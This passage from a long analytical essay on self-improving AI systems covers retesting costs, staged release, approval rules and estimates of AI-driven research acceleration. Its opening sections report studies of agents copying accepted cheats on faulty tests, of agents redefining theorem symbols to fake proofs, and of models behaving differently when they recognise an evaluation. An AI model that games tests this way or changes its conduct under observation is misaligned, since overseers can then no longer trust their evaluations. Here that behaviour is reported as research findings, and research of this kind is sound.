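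Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. This suggests that agents get a working method from the record as well as permission. Permission also matters, since adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

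Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

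The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished (39% and 32%).

These experiments are strong evidence that an agent can behave very differently in a team than when tested alone, because in a team it also reads the team's earlier work. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, since the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

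Similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving mathematical conjectures. One found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that the statement became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

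It is hard to tell from such incidents how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without it.

### Models that recognise a test

A modification can also weaken a test by making the model better at recognising it. If a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, and every test case contains some sign that it is one, the test has no examples of how the model behaves without that sign. As with the missing long files, neither reweighting nor a larger sample can supply them.

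Hsu and Arnesen (2026) write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often remark that they are in an evaluation, guess at its purpose, and occasionally change their behaviour as a result. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of deception and aware of evaluations could appear harmless during them and behave differently once deployed. Monitoring the system in use might reveal the difference, but that seems to be getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, judging by the institute's tests of unreleased systems.

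However, a model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A correct description had the opposite effect from a false one.

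A small experiment suggests that this may be changing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Claude Fable on a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore looks better by 46 percentage points with the line and by 23 without it, so half of the apparent improvement depends on a sentence that real users would never write. The author calls the work very tentative, and it uses a single artificial environment.

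Models also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so mistaking reality for a test doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

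Developers can make tests look more like real use. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI samples real conversations with released models and has an unreleased model respond to them. This gives the model less reason to suspect a test. But the conversations come from people using the older models, so the method still samples from $D(\text{old})$.

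### What a developer can see before release

A developer can detect part of each effect before release. The division below is an inference from how the effects work:

| Effect | Visible before release | Visible only in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| People adapt to the system | How it copes with responses that testers anticipate | How people actually respond |
| Selection favours changing the inputs | Whether the training method does this in a simulation | How far a real audience moves |
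| Output becomes training data | Lost variety, if the tests include rare cases | Model-written text building up in sources the developer doesn't control |
| Agents copy one another | Copying in a test team with a planted cheat | Cheats that nobody thought to plant |
| The model recognises tests | Whether hints about a test change its behaviour | What it does when nothing suggests a test |

Some effects are too rare to show up in a small test. If one agent in a thousand invents a certain cheat, a test team of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including one that does. Among 10,000 agents in use, at least one will almost certainly invent it, and the cheat can then spread to the rest through a shared library.

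Others depend on how many people use the system. In the one-number example with $e = 1.2$, suppose the outcome is a shared quantity, such as a price, that responds to the average prediction across the population. If only 1% of people receive the model's predictions, the average outcome is $1 + 0.012\,\theta$. Retraining during such a trial settles at about 1.01 and gives no sign that the predictions would grow without limit after a full release.

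## What it costs to test again under the new conditions

A small trial misses effects that depend on everyone using a system, but it reveals many others, which gives developers a good reply to the shift argument. The company can give the new editing tool to one team, let that team change which bugs it sends, score the agent on those bugs, and then keep or withdraw the tool. It doesn't have to predict what its developers will do with the tool, because the result already includes the shift term for that team. If such trials work, self-induced shift means that each improvement needs extra testing, but it doesn't prevent any. The pace of self-improvement then depends on how much work that testing takes and whether more computing power can reduce it.

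### How many tasks a test needs

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, the revised version of the SGM paper, give a number of tasks that is enough for a simple test. Both versions attempt every task and get a score between 0 and 1. Let $\mu$ be the candidate's true average lead, $\alpha_k$ the allowed chance of a false acceptance at the $k$-th attempt, and $\beta$ the chance of missing a real improvement. The test accepts the candidate if its observed lead exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)/n}$. Bad luck lowers the observed lead by more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)/n}$ with probability at most $\beta$. A true lead larger than the two amounts together is therefore enough, which gives

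$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Suppose the company is on its tenth attempt, has a total error budget of 5%, and wants a 90% chance of detecting a gain of 2 percentage points. The tenth attempt gets $0.05/(10 \times 11)$, or 1 in 2,200, so the number is

$$\frac{2}{0.02^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln 2200} + \sqrt{\ln 10}\right)^2 \approx 92{,}000$$

The number of tasks a test needs depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of earlier attempts. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 59,000 tasks at the first attempt and 126,000 at the hundredth, but detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many.

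The 92,000 tasks are sufficient for one conservative test, and other tests can need far fewer. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the two versions' scores differ by a full point on every task. Real versions usually agree on most tasks. For their image classifier, Wu and colleagues used a test that counts only the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong. The last column below applies that test, using a standard approximation, to two versions that disagree on a fifth of tasks:

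| True gain | Conservative formula | Right-or-wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 92,000 | 10,600 |
| 5 points | 14,700 | 1,700 |
| 10 points | 3,700 | 400 |

If the versions disagree on only a tenth of tasks, a 2-point gain needs about 5,300.

Even with better statistics, retesting can require many observations. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a 10-point gain at the tenth attempt with at most 512 observations, when one version beats the other on every task. Their test detects the gain 4.6% of the time, and no test with the same error rate could detect it more than 14.6% of the time.

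Small tests also reject good changes. In an experiment on data-science programming problems, Cai and colleagues generated 288 edits to an agent's scaffold and tested them on 48 tasks for each of four setups. Only 2 edits passed. On separate tasks with repeated runs, 26–39% of the edits met the researchers' target, depending on how the edits were generated, although these percentages are very uncertain. One edit that the original test had rejected for lack of evidence raised the average score on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points.

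Testing also takes more runs as an agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap. The minimum they prove is ten times as high for an agent that scores 99% as for one that scores 90%.

### Total cost and elapsed time

Some systems take little time to retest. Wu and colleagues compared two image classifiers on 25,000 draws in about 31 seconds on a single GPU, after more than four hours of training. At that speed, 92,000 comparisons would take less than two minutes.

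Agents' tasks take much longer. Suppose an agent costs $5 an hour to run, an invented price, and the company can run 1,000 agents at once. Both versions attempt every task, so 92,000 tasks mean 184,000 runs:

| Number of tasks | Time per run | Total cost | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92,000 | One minute | $15,000 | 3 hours |
| 10,600 | One minute | $1,800 | 21 minutes |
| 92,000 | One day | $22 million | 6 months |
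| 10,600 | One day | $2.5 million | 3 weeks |

With more computing power, enough agents could run at once to finish the day-long tests in a day, the length of one task, at the same total cost. Cheaper computing power can reduce that cost, but neither change helps if the tasks don't exist yet.

### Tasks that only the candidate attracts

The figures above are for the measured gain. Estimating the true gain takes more tasks because each version is tested on its own set, so the results can't be paired and differences in task difficulty no longer cancel out. With success rates of 60% and 62%, the tenth attempt would need about 25,000 tasks per version. With rates of 60% and 67%, like those in the archive test of the editing tool, it would need about 2,000 per version.

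If the company's developers report 1,000 bugs a month, collecting 2,000 takes two months and collecting 25,000 takes just over two years. More computing power would not make them report bugs faster. A service that receives a million requests a day would collect 25,000 in less than an hour, so the delay would come mainly from the time its users take to change their habits.

The company can restore the pairs by saving the bugs that arrive under the candidate and running the old agent on copies of them. But this measures $U(\text{new}, D(\text{new})) - U(\text{old}, D(\text{new}))$, which is how much better the candidate is at the bugs that arrive under it. The company should use this figure if developers would keep sending long files whichever agent it installed. If they would go back to short files under the old agent, the company should compare each agent on the bugs that arrive when that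 agent is installed.

Measuring how much the mix of tasks has changed is easier, because nobody has to grade the agent's answers. Cai and colleagues sort tasks into fixed categories and compare the share in each category before and after. With ten categories and 10,000 tasks from each period, their formula estimates the total variation distance between the shares to within about 0.06, with 95% confidence. The distance limits the shift term only if the agent does about equally well on all the tasks in a category. A category called "database requests" would be too broad if some requests were routine and others nearly impossible.

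### Staged release and rollback

Releasing the candidate in stages, starting with a small share of the work, limits the damage but slows the collection of evidence. If the company sends 5% of its bugs, or 50 a month, to a candidate whose fix rate is 20 percentage points lower, it loses about 10 fixes a month. But collecting results on 2,000 bugs would take more than three years.

How the company chooses the 5% also matters. If its software sends one in twenty bugs to the new agent at random, no developer will learn that the agent can now handle long files, so the incoming bugs will stay the same. A whole team that gets the new agent can change its habits. The company should also keep another team on the old agent during the same months, so that it doesn't mistake an outside change, such as a new version of the programming language, for an effect of the new agent.

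Rollback restores the previous version when a trial goes badly. Some of the researchers behind Cai and colleagues' theory had earlier built MOSS, which rewrites an agent's source code, asks the user to approve each update, and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that edits one component of the scaffold at a time, tests both versions on the same tasks, and stores each accepted edit with the information needed to reverse it.

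Editing one component at a time makes it easier to tell which edit caused a result. But even a one-line edit can cause a large distribution shift, for example by giving an agent access to the internet.

Wu and colleagues point out that rolling back to an old version may not recover the resources already spent or the opportunities that a different path would have offered. *Code as Agent Harness* lists "rollback semantics", which define what a rollback should undo, as an unsolved problem.

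### Small steps

Another way to limit shift, used in reinforcement learning, is to change behaviour only slightly at a time. In conservative policy iteration, a method from 2002, the candidate chooses each action with a small probability $\alpha$, and otherwise the incumbent chooses it.

Let $J$ be the expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Let $A$ be the average advantage of the candidate's actions in the situations that the incumbent visits, and $M$ the largest size that this advantage has in any situation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* restates the guarantee, which can be written as

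$$J(\text{mixture}) - J(\text{old}) \ge \frac{\alpha A}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\gamma M \alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In words, the reward rises by at least the gain predicted from the situations the incumbent encounters, minus an allowance for shift that grows with the square of $\alpha$. The allowance is squared because the candidate has to act twice for the shift to do harm, once to reach an unfamiliar situation and again to choose badly there. Halving $\alpha$ halves the predicted gain but cuts the allowance to a quarter, so if $A$ is positive, a small enough step guarantees some gain.

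However, the guaranteed steps are tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which means looking about 100 steps ahead, and $A$ equal to half of $M$, the guarantee is largest when the candidate chooses only about one action in 800. Trust-region methods limit how much the new policy's action probabilities can differ from the old policy's, and their theoretical allowance also grows with the square of the limit. In practice, these methods take larger steps than the theory guarantees.

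Staged release limits only how many tasks are affected. When the candidate takes over a whole task, it chooses every action, so the shift within that task is as large as it would be after full release. Staged release is therefore not a small step in this sense. The small-step guarantee also assumes that the environment keeps responding to the same action in the same way, so it doesn't cover developers who learn to send different bugs.

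### SEA's penalty for shift

SEA, the architecture that Sengupta published in July 2026, builds a correction for shift into the acceptance test. Both versions attempt the same batch of tasks. SEA accepts the candidate if

$$L - \varepsilon\, W_1(R_{\text{new}}, R_{\text{old}}) \ge -0.02$$

Here $L$ is a cautious lower estimate of the candidate's average lead, and $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance between the two versions' rewards on the batch. The weight $\varepsilon$, 0.1 by default, represents how strongly a change to the agent shifts its work.

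Sengupta leaves open whether the limit on false acceptances still holds when the agent proposes its own edits and those edits change its work. The correction requires a known limit on $\varepsilon$, but the user has to choose that limit, and Sengupta offers no method for estimating it during use that comes with a guarantee.

The gate was also too slow for the full coding runs, so Sengupta left it out of them. A round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other controllers combined. In its one separate run, the gate accepted no edits, and the agent solved 36 of 52 tasks. The control, which had the same configuration, solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, so a single run on 52 tasks can establish little.

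The gate's formula helps explain why it accepted nothing. Even at the first attempt, with all 52 tasks in the batch, an edit would have needed a lead of about 50 percentage points to pass. The control was only 44 points short of solving every task, so even an edit that solved them all would have failed.

The penalty depends only on rewards from one shared batch of tasks, so it can't reflect what people will send afterwards. This, rather than speed, is its main problem. If the batch contains no database requests, connecting the agent to a database may leave every reward unchanged. The penalty is then zero, even if database requests later make up 40% of the agent's work.

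With pass-or-fail rewards, the earth mover's distance is the absolute difference between the two success rates, so the penalty adds no information beyond those rates. A candidate that leads by 4 points loses 0.4 points, whether the edit improved a calculation or opened a network connection. With partial credit, the penalty can be large even when the average hasn't changed. If the old version gets half marks on two tasks and the new one gets full marks on one and none on the other, the distance is 0.5.

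To detect new situations, a penalty would have to compare the situations themselves, including the files the agent opens and the replies its tools return. Sengupta's definition of the deployment distribution includes prompts, tool calls and the environment's responses, but the gate compares only rewards. A broader comparison could catch unfamiliar situations during the test, though it would still miss requests nobody has sent yet.

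Even if $L$ is correct every time, the tolerance of 0.02 lets each accepted edit make the agent up to 2 points worse, so ten such edits could make it 20 points worse.

### How small losses add up in medical software

Medical regulators face the same risk when they approve successive versions of an algorithm. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates rules for approving updates. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each later update separately. It had just proposed letting manufacturers agree with it in advance on which changes they might make and how they would check them.

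In the simulations, an update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick people the algorithm identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points. One simulated manufacturer submitted versions that were each 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Every two approvals left the algorithm 1.25 points worse on both. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before, but after 20 approvals the algorithm would be 12.5 points worse on both measures.

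This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. It occurred consistently when the rule compared each update only with the latest approved version. Rules that compared each update with every previously approved version controlled it. In another simulation, the proposed updates alternately improved and declined. Comparing them only with the original version worked badly there, because the rule approved almost any version that was still about as good as the original.

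Stricter rules lowered average performance in that second simulation too. The rule based only on the latest version performed best on average, because its individual tests were easier to pass.

A developer of AI agents can copy the remedy by keeping old versions and running them on current tasks alongside each candidate. This takes more runs but no new tasks. However, Feng and colleagues assumed a constant population of patients. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier error control holds only if the data distribution stays the same. If each update changes which patients take the test, a version that was worse last year may be better now.

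The FDA has since adopted the idea of agreeing on changes in advance. Under its final guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. This is closer to approving a class of self-modifications than to approving whatever a system proposes.

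### Where re-testing fails

A trial can reveal some harms only by causing them. If a new version sends private customer records to strangers, withdrawing it doesn't make the records private again. A sandbox can prevent such harm if the testers anticipated it. For other irreversible actions, the developer has to withhold permission or require a person's approval, because the harm would be done before a trial could measure the average result.

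Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Suppose an edit raises the task completion rate by 2 percentage points, but once in every 100,000 tasks it deletes a customer's database, which cancels the benefit of 5,000 completed tasks. For every 100 tasks, the edit then adds 2 completions but does expected harm equal to losing 5. A trial of 25,000 tasks, enough to detect a 2-point gain, has a 78% chance of including no deletions. It takes about 300,000 tasks without a deletion to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a trial of that size in real use would delete three databases on average. The guarantee of Wu and colleagues doesn't limit catastrophic losses either, because it concerns the average score.

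Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, whose results may change what patients and doctors do. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the disease, nobody can tell from that patient whether the warning was correct. The developer would have to withhold some warnings to find out, which may be unethical.

Slow social effects can take longer to appear than any reasonable trial lasts. In the earlier example, the measured gain was 0.040 and the full shift term was −0.044, so the change did slightly more harm than good. Suppose users adapt gradually, with half of the remaining shift appearing every six months. After one month, only 11% of it has appeared, and the change still looks like a gain of about 0.035. It takes 20 months for 90% to appear. A developer that releases a new version every month would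 have released about 20 more by then, and would struggle to tell which version caused the decline.

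## How much of plausible self-improvement is sensitive

If only one of those 20 releases could have changed how people use the system, the developer would know which one to examine. The pace of self-improvement also depends on how common such changes are. Re-testing slows it slightly if most useful changes leave the system's work as it was, and substantially if most of them alter it. But "most" can refer to the number of changes, their contribution to measured progress, or their contribution to the ability to make further progress, and the three can give very different answers.

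Suppose the company makes 40 changes to its coding agent in a year. One connects the agent to the customer database, which alters the agent's work, and the other 39 fix small faults. In the earlier example, the agent with the connection completed 132 more requests a month than the agent without it, and 120 of those needed the database. If the small fixes produced the other 12, the connection accounts for 91% of the gain, though it is only one change in 40. On an archive of old bugs that never needed the database, the connection would account for none of the gain.

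A change can also matter mainly through the later changes it makes possible. If the agent's own tests run in half the time, it completes no extra requests this month, but the company can try twice as many edits next month. Whatever those edits achieve is partly due to the faster tests.

### Counting changes

Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,250 papers in their survey by what the system improves:

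| What the system improves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its scaffold and skills | 393 | 31% |
| Its weights, through a training phase | 340 | 27% |
| The judges and tests that score it | 318 | 25% |
| The research process itself | 139 | 11% |
| Nothing directly (theory, limits and safety) | 60 | 5% |

These categories don't match the five kinds of change. The largest includes both agents that only revise a draft, which makes no lasting change to the agent, and agents that write themselves new tools. A paper on training may describe a model that gets better at the same exercises or one that learns to work for much longer.

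The papers on judges and tests come closest to matching one of the five kinds, but their share partly reflects how Chen and colleagues searched. Their first search found 871 papers, and they then added 379 in areas it had covered thinly, including self-evaluation. Although a quarter of the papers concern evaluators, Chen and colleagues found few systems that rewrite their own definition of success without human review.

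Even a perfect classification of studies would not give the number of changes, because one study can make several kinds of change. In their census of 114 studies, Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish corrections to a single answer, lasting changes to the system, changes to the part that proposes improvements, and changes to the criterion of success. They also describe a "scope gap", where researchers claim improvement in open-ended domains but test it only on problems whose answers a computer can check. Published successes probably lean towards such problems, since self-improvement has been strongest there.

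Published research is also an unrepresentative sample of what laboratories do. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders see only what laboratories publish, which hides the most advanced work in particular. A laboratory has a commercial reason to advertise a new ability and keep a cheaper training method secret, which would make sensitive changes look more common than they are. But it may also keep quiet about the tools and permissions it gives its internal agents, which would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

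### Efficiency and new abilities

Studies of measured progress usually separate better algorithms from greater computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's capability by its effective compute. This is the computing power used to train it, times a multiplier for how much better the algorithms have become. Suppose algorithms normally supply a share $w$ of the growth in effective compute. If that growth doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must have become faster by a factor of

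$$\frac{1+w}{w}$$

The factor is 3 if algorithms normally supply half the growth and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) measures algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. By one such measure, the training compute a model needs to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

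Most algorithmic progress is a gain on a fixed benchmark, so it is not immune to distribution shift. A new model that matches GPT-2's average accuracy with less compute still makes different predictions, some better and some worse. Its developer knows only that the two models are equally good on the text used for the comparison. Only progress that leaves outputs unchanged, such as AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, belongs with the behaviour-preserving changes.

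A developer with an algorithm 2.5 times as efficient can use it to train an equally good model for 40% of the cost, or a better model for the same cost. The better model may attract new kinds of work that the cheaper one doesn't, even though both use the same algorithm. Dividing progress into algorithms and computing power therefore can't show how much of it is sensitive.

A decomposition can still show whether progress needs new data from the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as more data. If that is right, a laboratory can make more progress with the data it already has, and a shortage of new data is less likely to stop it. The laboratory would still need current data to learn how people have responded to its latest model.

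Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence that progress has accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of capability. Models that reason before answering seem to have driven the acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit those three measures best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

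Reasoning models spend much longer working from text they wrote themselves, so this advance is more like lengthening a task than reducing the compute a calculation needs. As with other longer tasks, developers could test the models at full length straight away. If this reading is correct, one of the largest recent gains came from a change that altered its own conditions, and testing it didn't require a long wait for the outside world to respond.

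### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some of the best public evidence on progress inside a leading laboratory. The evaluators worked there from August to October 2026, studied internal records and interviewed about 15 staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the evaluators judged Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them.

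The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it is.

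METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more of it. He uses a model in which

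$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment compute}^{0.45}$$

If labour and experiments grow in the same proportion, labour supplies 55% of the growth in the logarithm of progress. Some of that labour comes from newly hired people, so AI's share is below 55%. The split also affects the cost of re-testing, because laboratories check their ideas by running experiments. If experiments are nearly as important as labour, a laboratory already spends heavily on testing and can buy much more of it.

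METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redactions make it hard to tell what kinds of change caused the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that the public report gives no figures for the acceleration at individual stages of training or for AI's share of it at each stage.

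### What these figures say about the five kinds of change

Anthropic's index measures only fixed benchmarks, so the acceleration it shows is in gains on those benchmarks. A new tool, a longer time limit or a better training method would appear only as higher scores on the same tasks. The index can't show whether the models' real work changed, or how well they did on any new work.

Anthropic's researchers use its models in their daily work, so the models are deployed in the laboratory as well as tested there. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. This is a self-induced shift, because the models now work on experiments that nobody would have run without them. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the shift did not cancel the benefit, at least for research on well-specified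 tasks. This is an inference from the overall result, because METR did not measure a shift term.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, but this figure measures only who leads the work. Claude might lead the search for a faster kernel, which preserves behaviour, or the choice of data for the next model, which changes what that model learns. A rise in the 26% would show that AI was doing more of the research, but not whether the results needed testing outside the laboratory.

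Figures for code have the same limitation. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that the increase still implies more than twice the output per researcher, if the quality of each line hasn't fallen. The amount of code also doesn't indicate how sensitive the changes are, since even a one-line edit can cause a large shift.

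### What a slow remainder does to the pace

We can work out how much the shares would matter without knowing them. Suppose a share $f$ of the work behind each improvement becomes $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, which gave the effect of a faster kernel on a training run, then gives the speedup for research as a whole. If 60% of the work runs ten times faster, the whole runs $1/(0.4+0.06)$, or 2.2, times faster. At 90%, it runs 5.3 times faster. However large $s$ becomes, the speedup can't exceed 2.5 in the first case or 10 in the second. If the rest of the work were all waiting for the outside world to respond to each change, these would be the limits that re-testing puts on self-improvement.

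Amdahl's law assumes that every improvement needs the same amounts of fast and slow work, and that more of one can't replace any of the other. In research, more of one can often make up for less of the other. Suppose a researcher with good judgement picks ideas that work one time in five, while ideas picked at random work one time in 20. Without the researcher, a laboratory can find just as many good ideas by running four times as many experiments, if it has the computing power.

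A common way to allow for such replacement is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which Cotra uses for labour and experiments. With the same shares, it gives a speedup of $s^f$:

| Share that speeds up | Fixed proportions, 10 times faster | Fixed proportions, 100 times faster | Cobb-Douglas, 10 times faster | Cobb-Douglas, 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 63 |

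The choice of formula matters little at first but a great deal once AI is very fast. If 40% of the work stays slow, speeding up the rest from 10 to 100 times adds little under fixed proportions, but makes research four times as fast under Cobb-Douglas. Real research probably lies between the two, because extra experiments can make up for some missing judgement but can't reveal what users will do next month.

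Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%, without committing to either formula. They let elasticities change as AI improves. If models become much better while computing power for experiments stays the same, the elasticity of research with respect to capability may fall as experiments become the bottleneck. People, data, and the computing power for training or running models can become bottlenecks in the same way. In a richer version of their model, a company with better AI earns more and can buy more computing power and data, which eases these bottlenecks somewhat.

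Running the calculation backwards from the observed speedup gives a share of work that sped up, but this is not an estimate of the insulated share. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If $s$ is 12 and the whole runs twice as fast, fixed proportions imply that 55% of the work sped up, while Cobb-Douglas implies 28%. However, the 12 comes from emoji votes about people's own jobs, and much of the remaining time may go on waiting for training runs, which doesn't depend on how users respond.

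Cotra reasons in the other direction, from the speed of progress to the productivity of researchers. She assumes that algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour productivity, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. With Tadepalli's exponents, the range is 3.5 to 7.4. She suggests that the figure today may be nearer ten, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. On this account, a large speedup in the researchers' part of the work has so far produced a much smaller speedup overall.

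### When gains feed further gains

A higher pace is different from a pace that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ the rate at which it improves and $C$ the capability of the models. In their basic model, the condition is

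$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it has been well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. The product is the effect through AI, since better algorithms make better models, which find more algorithms. With invented elasticities of 0.4 for the first term and 0.5 and 0.8 for the product, the sum is 0.8 and the growth rate falls over time. If the effect of capability on research rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the sum becomes 1.04 and progress accelerates.

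AI research appears to be below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration but moving towards it, according to a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%, which would double productivity every five points. They estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point, which doubles productivity every eight points. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and that the gain per point has been increasing lately.

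Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a model that has an explicit place for testing. A small gain in research ability grows from one development cycle to the next if

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain could raise later productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that effect that survives evaluation and integration into the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If $a$ is twice $\sigma$, more than half of the effect has to survive for the gain to grow. With $\chi = 0.6$ the gain grows by a factor of up to 1.2 per cycle, and with $\chi = 0.4$ it fades.

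Burtsev doesn't discuss self-induced shift, but it could affect this loop by lowering $\chi$, if gains disappear under the new conditions or a strict test rejects them. It could also lengthen the cycle, since waiting for results takes time. Only the fall in $\chi$ can stop gains from growing, but a long wait can greatly slow their growth. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.2$, a small gain can become at most about 8.9 times as large in a year of monthly cycles, but at most 1.44 times as large in a year of six-month cycles.

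Burtsev's model also shows why a doubled pace is weak evidence of a self-amplifying loop. More staff and computing power speed up everything without changing $\mathcal{R}$, so a laboratory can progress quickly while its gains fade, or cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's finding that AI caused most of the speedup shows that models help with research, but not that each gain makes the next one larger. Chen, Zhu and Zheng argue that showing compounding would require repeatedly testing earlier and later improvers on the same starting system and finding a growing advantage for the later ones.

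### Whether insulated gains are enough

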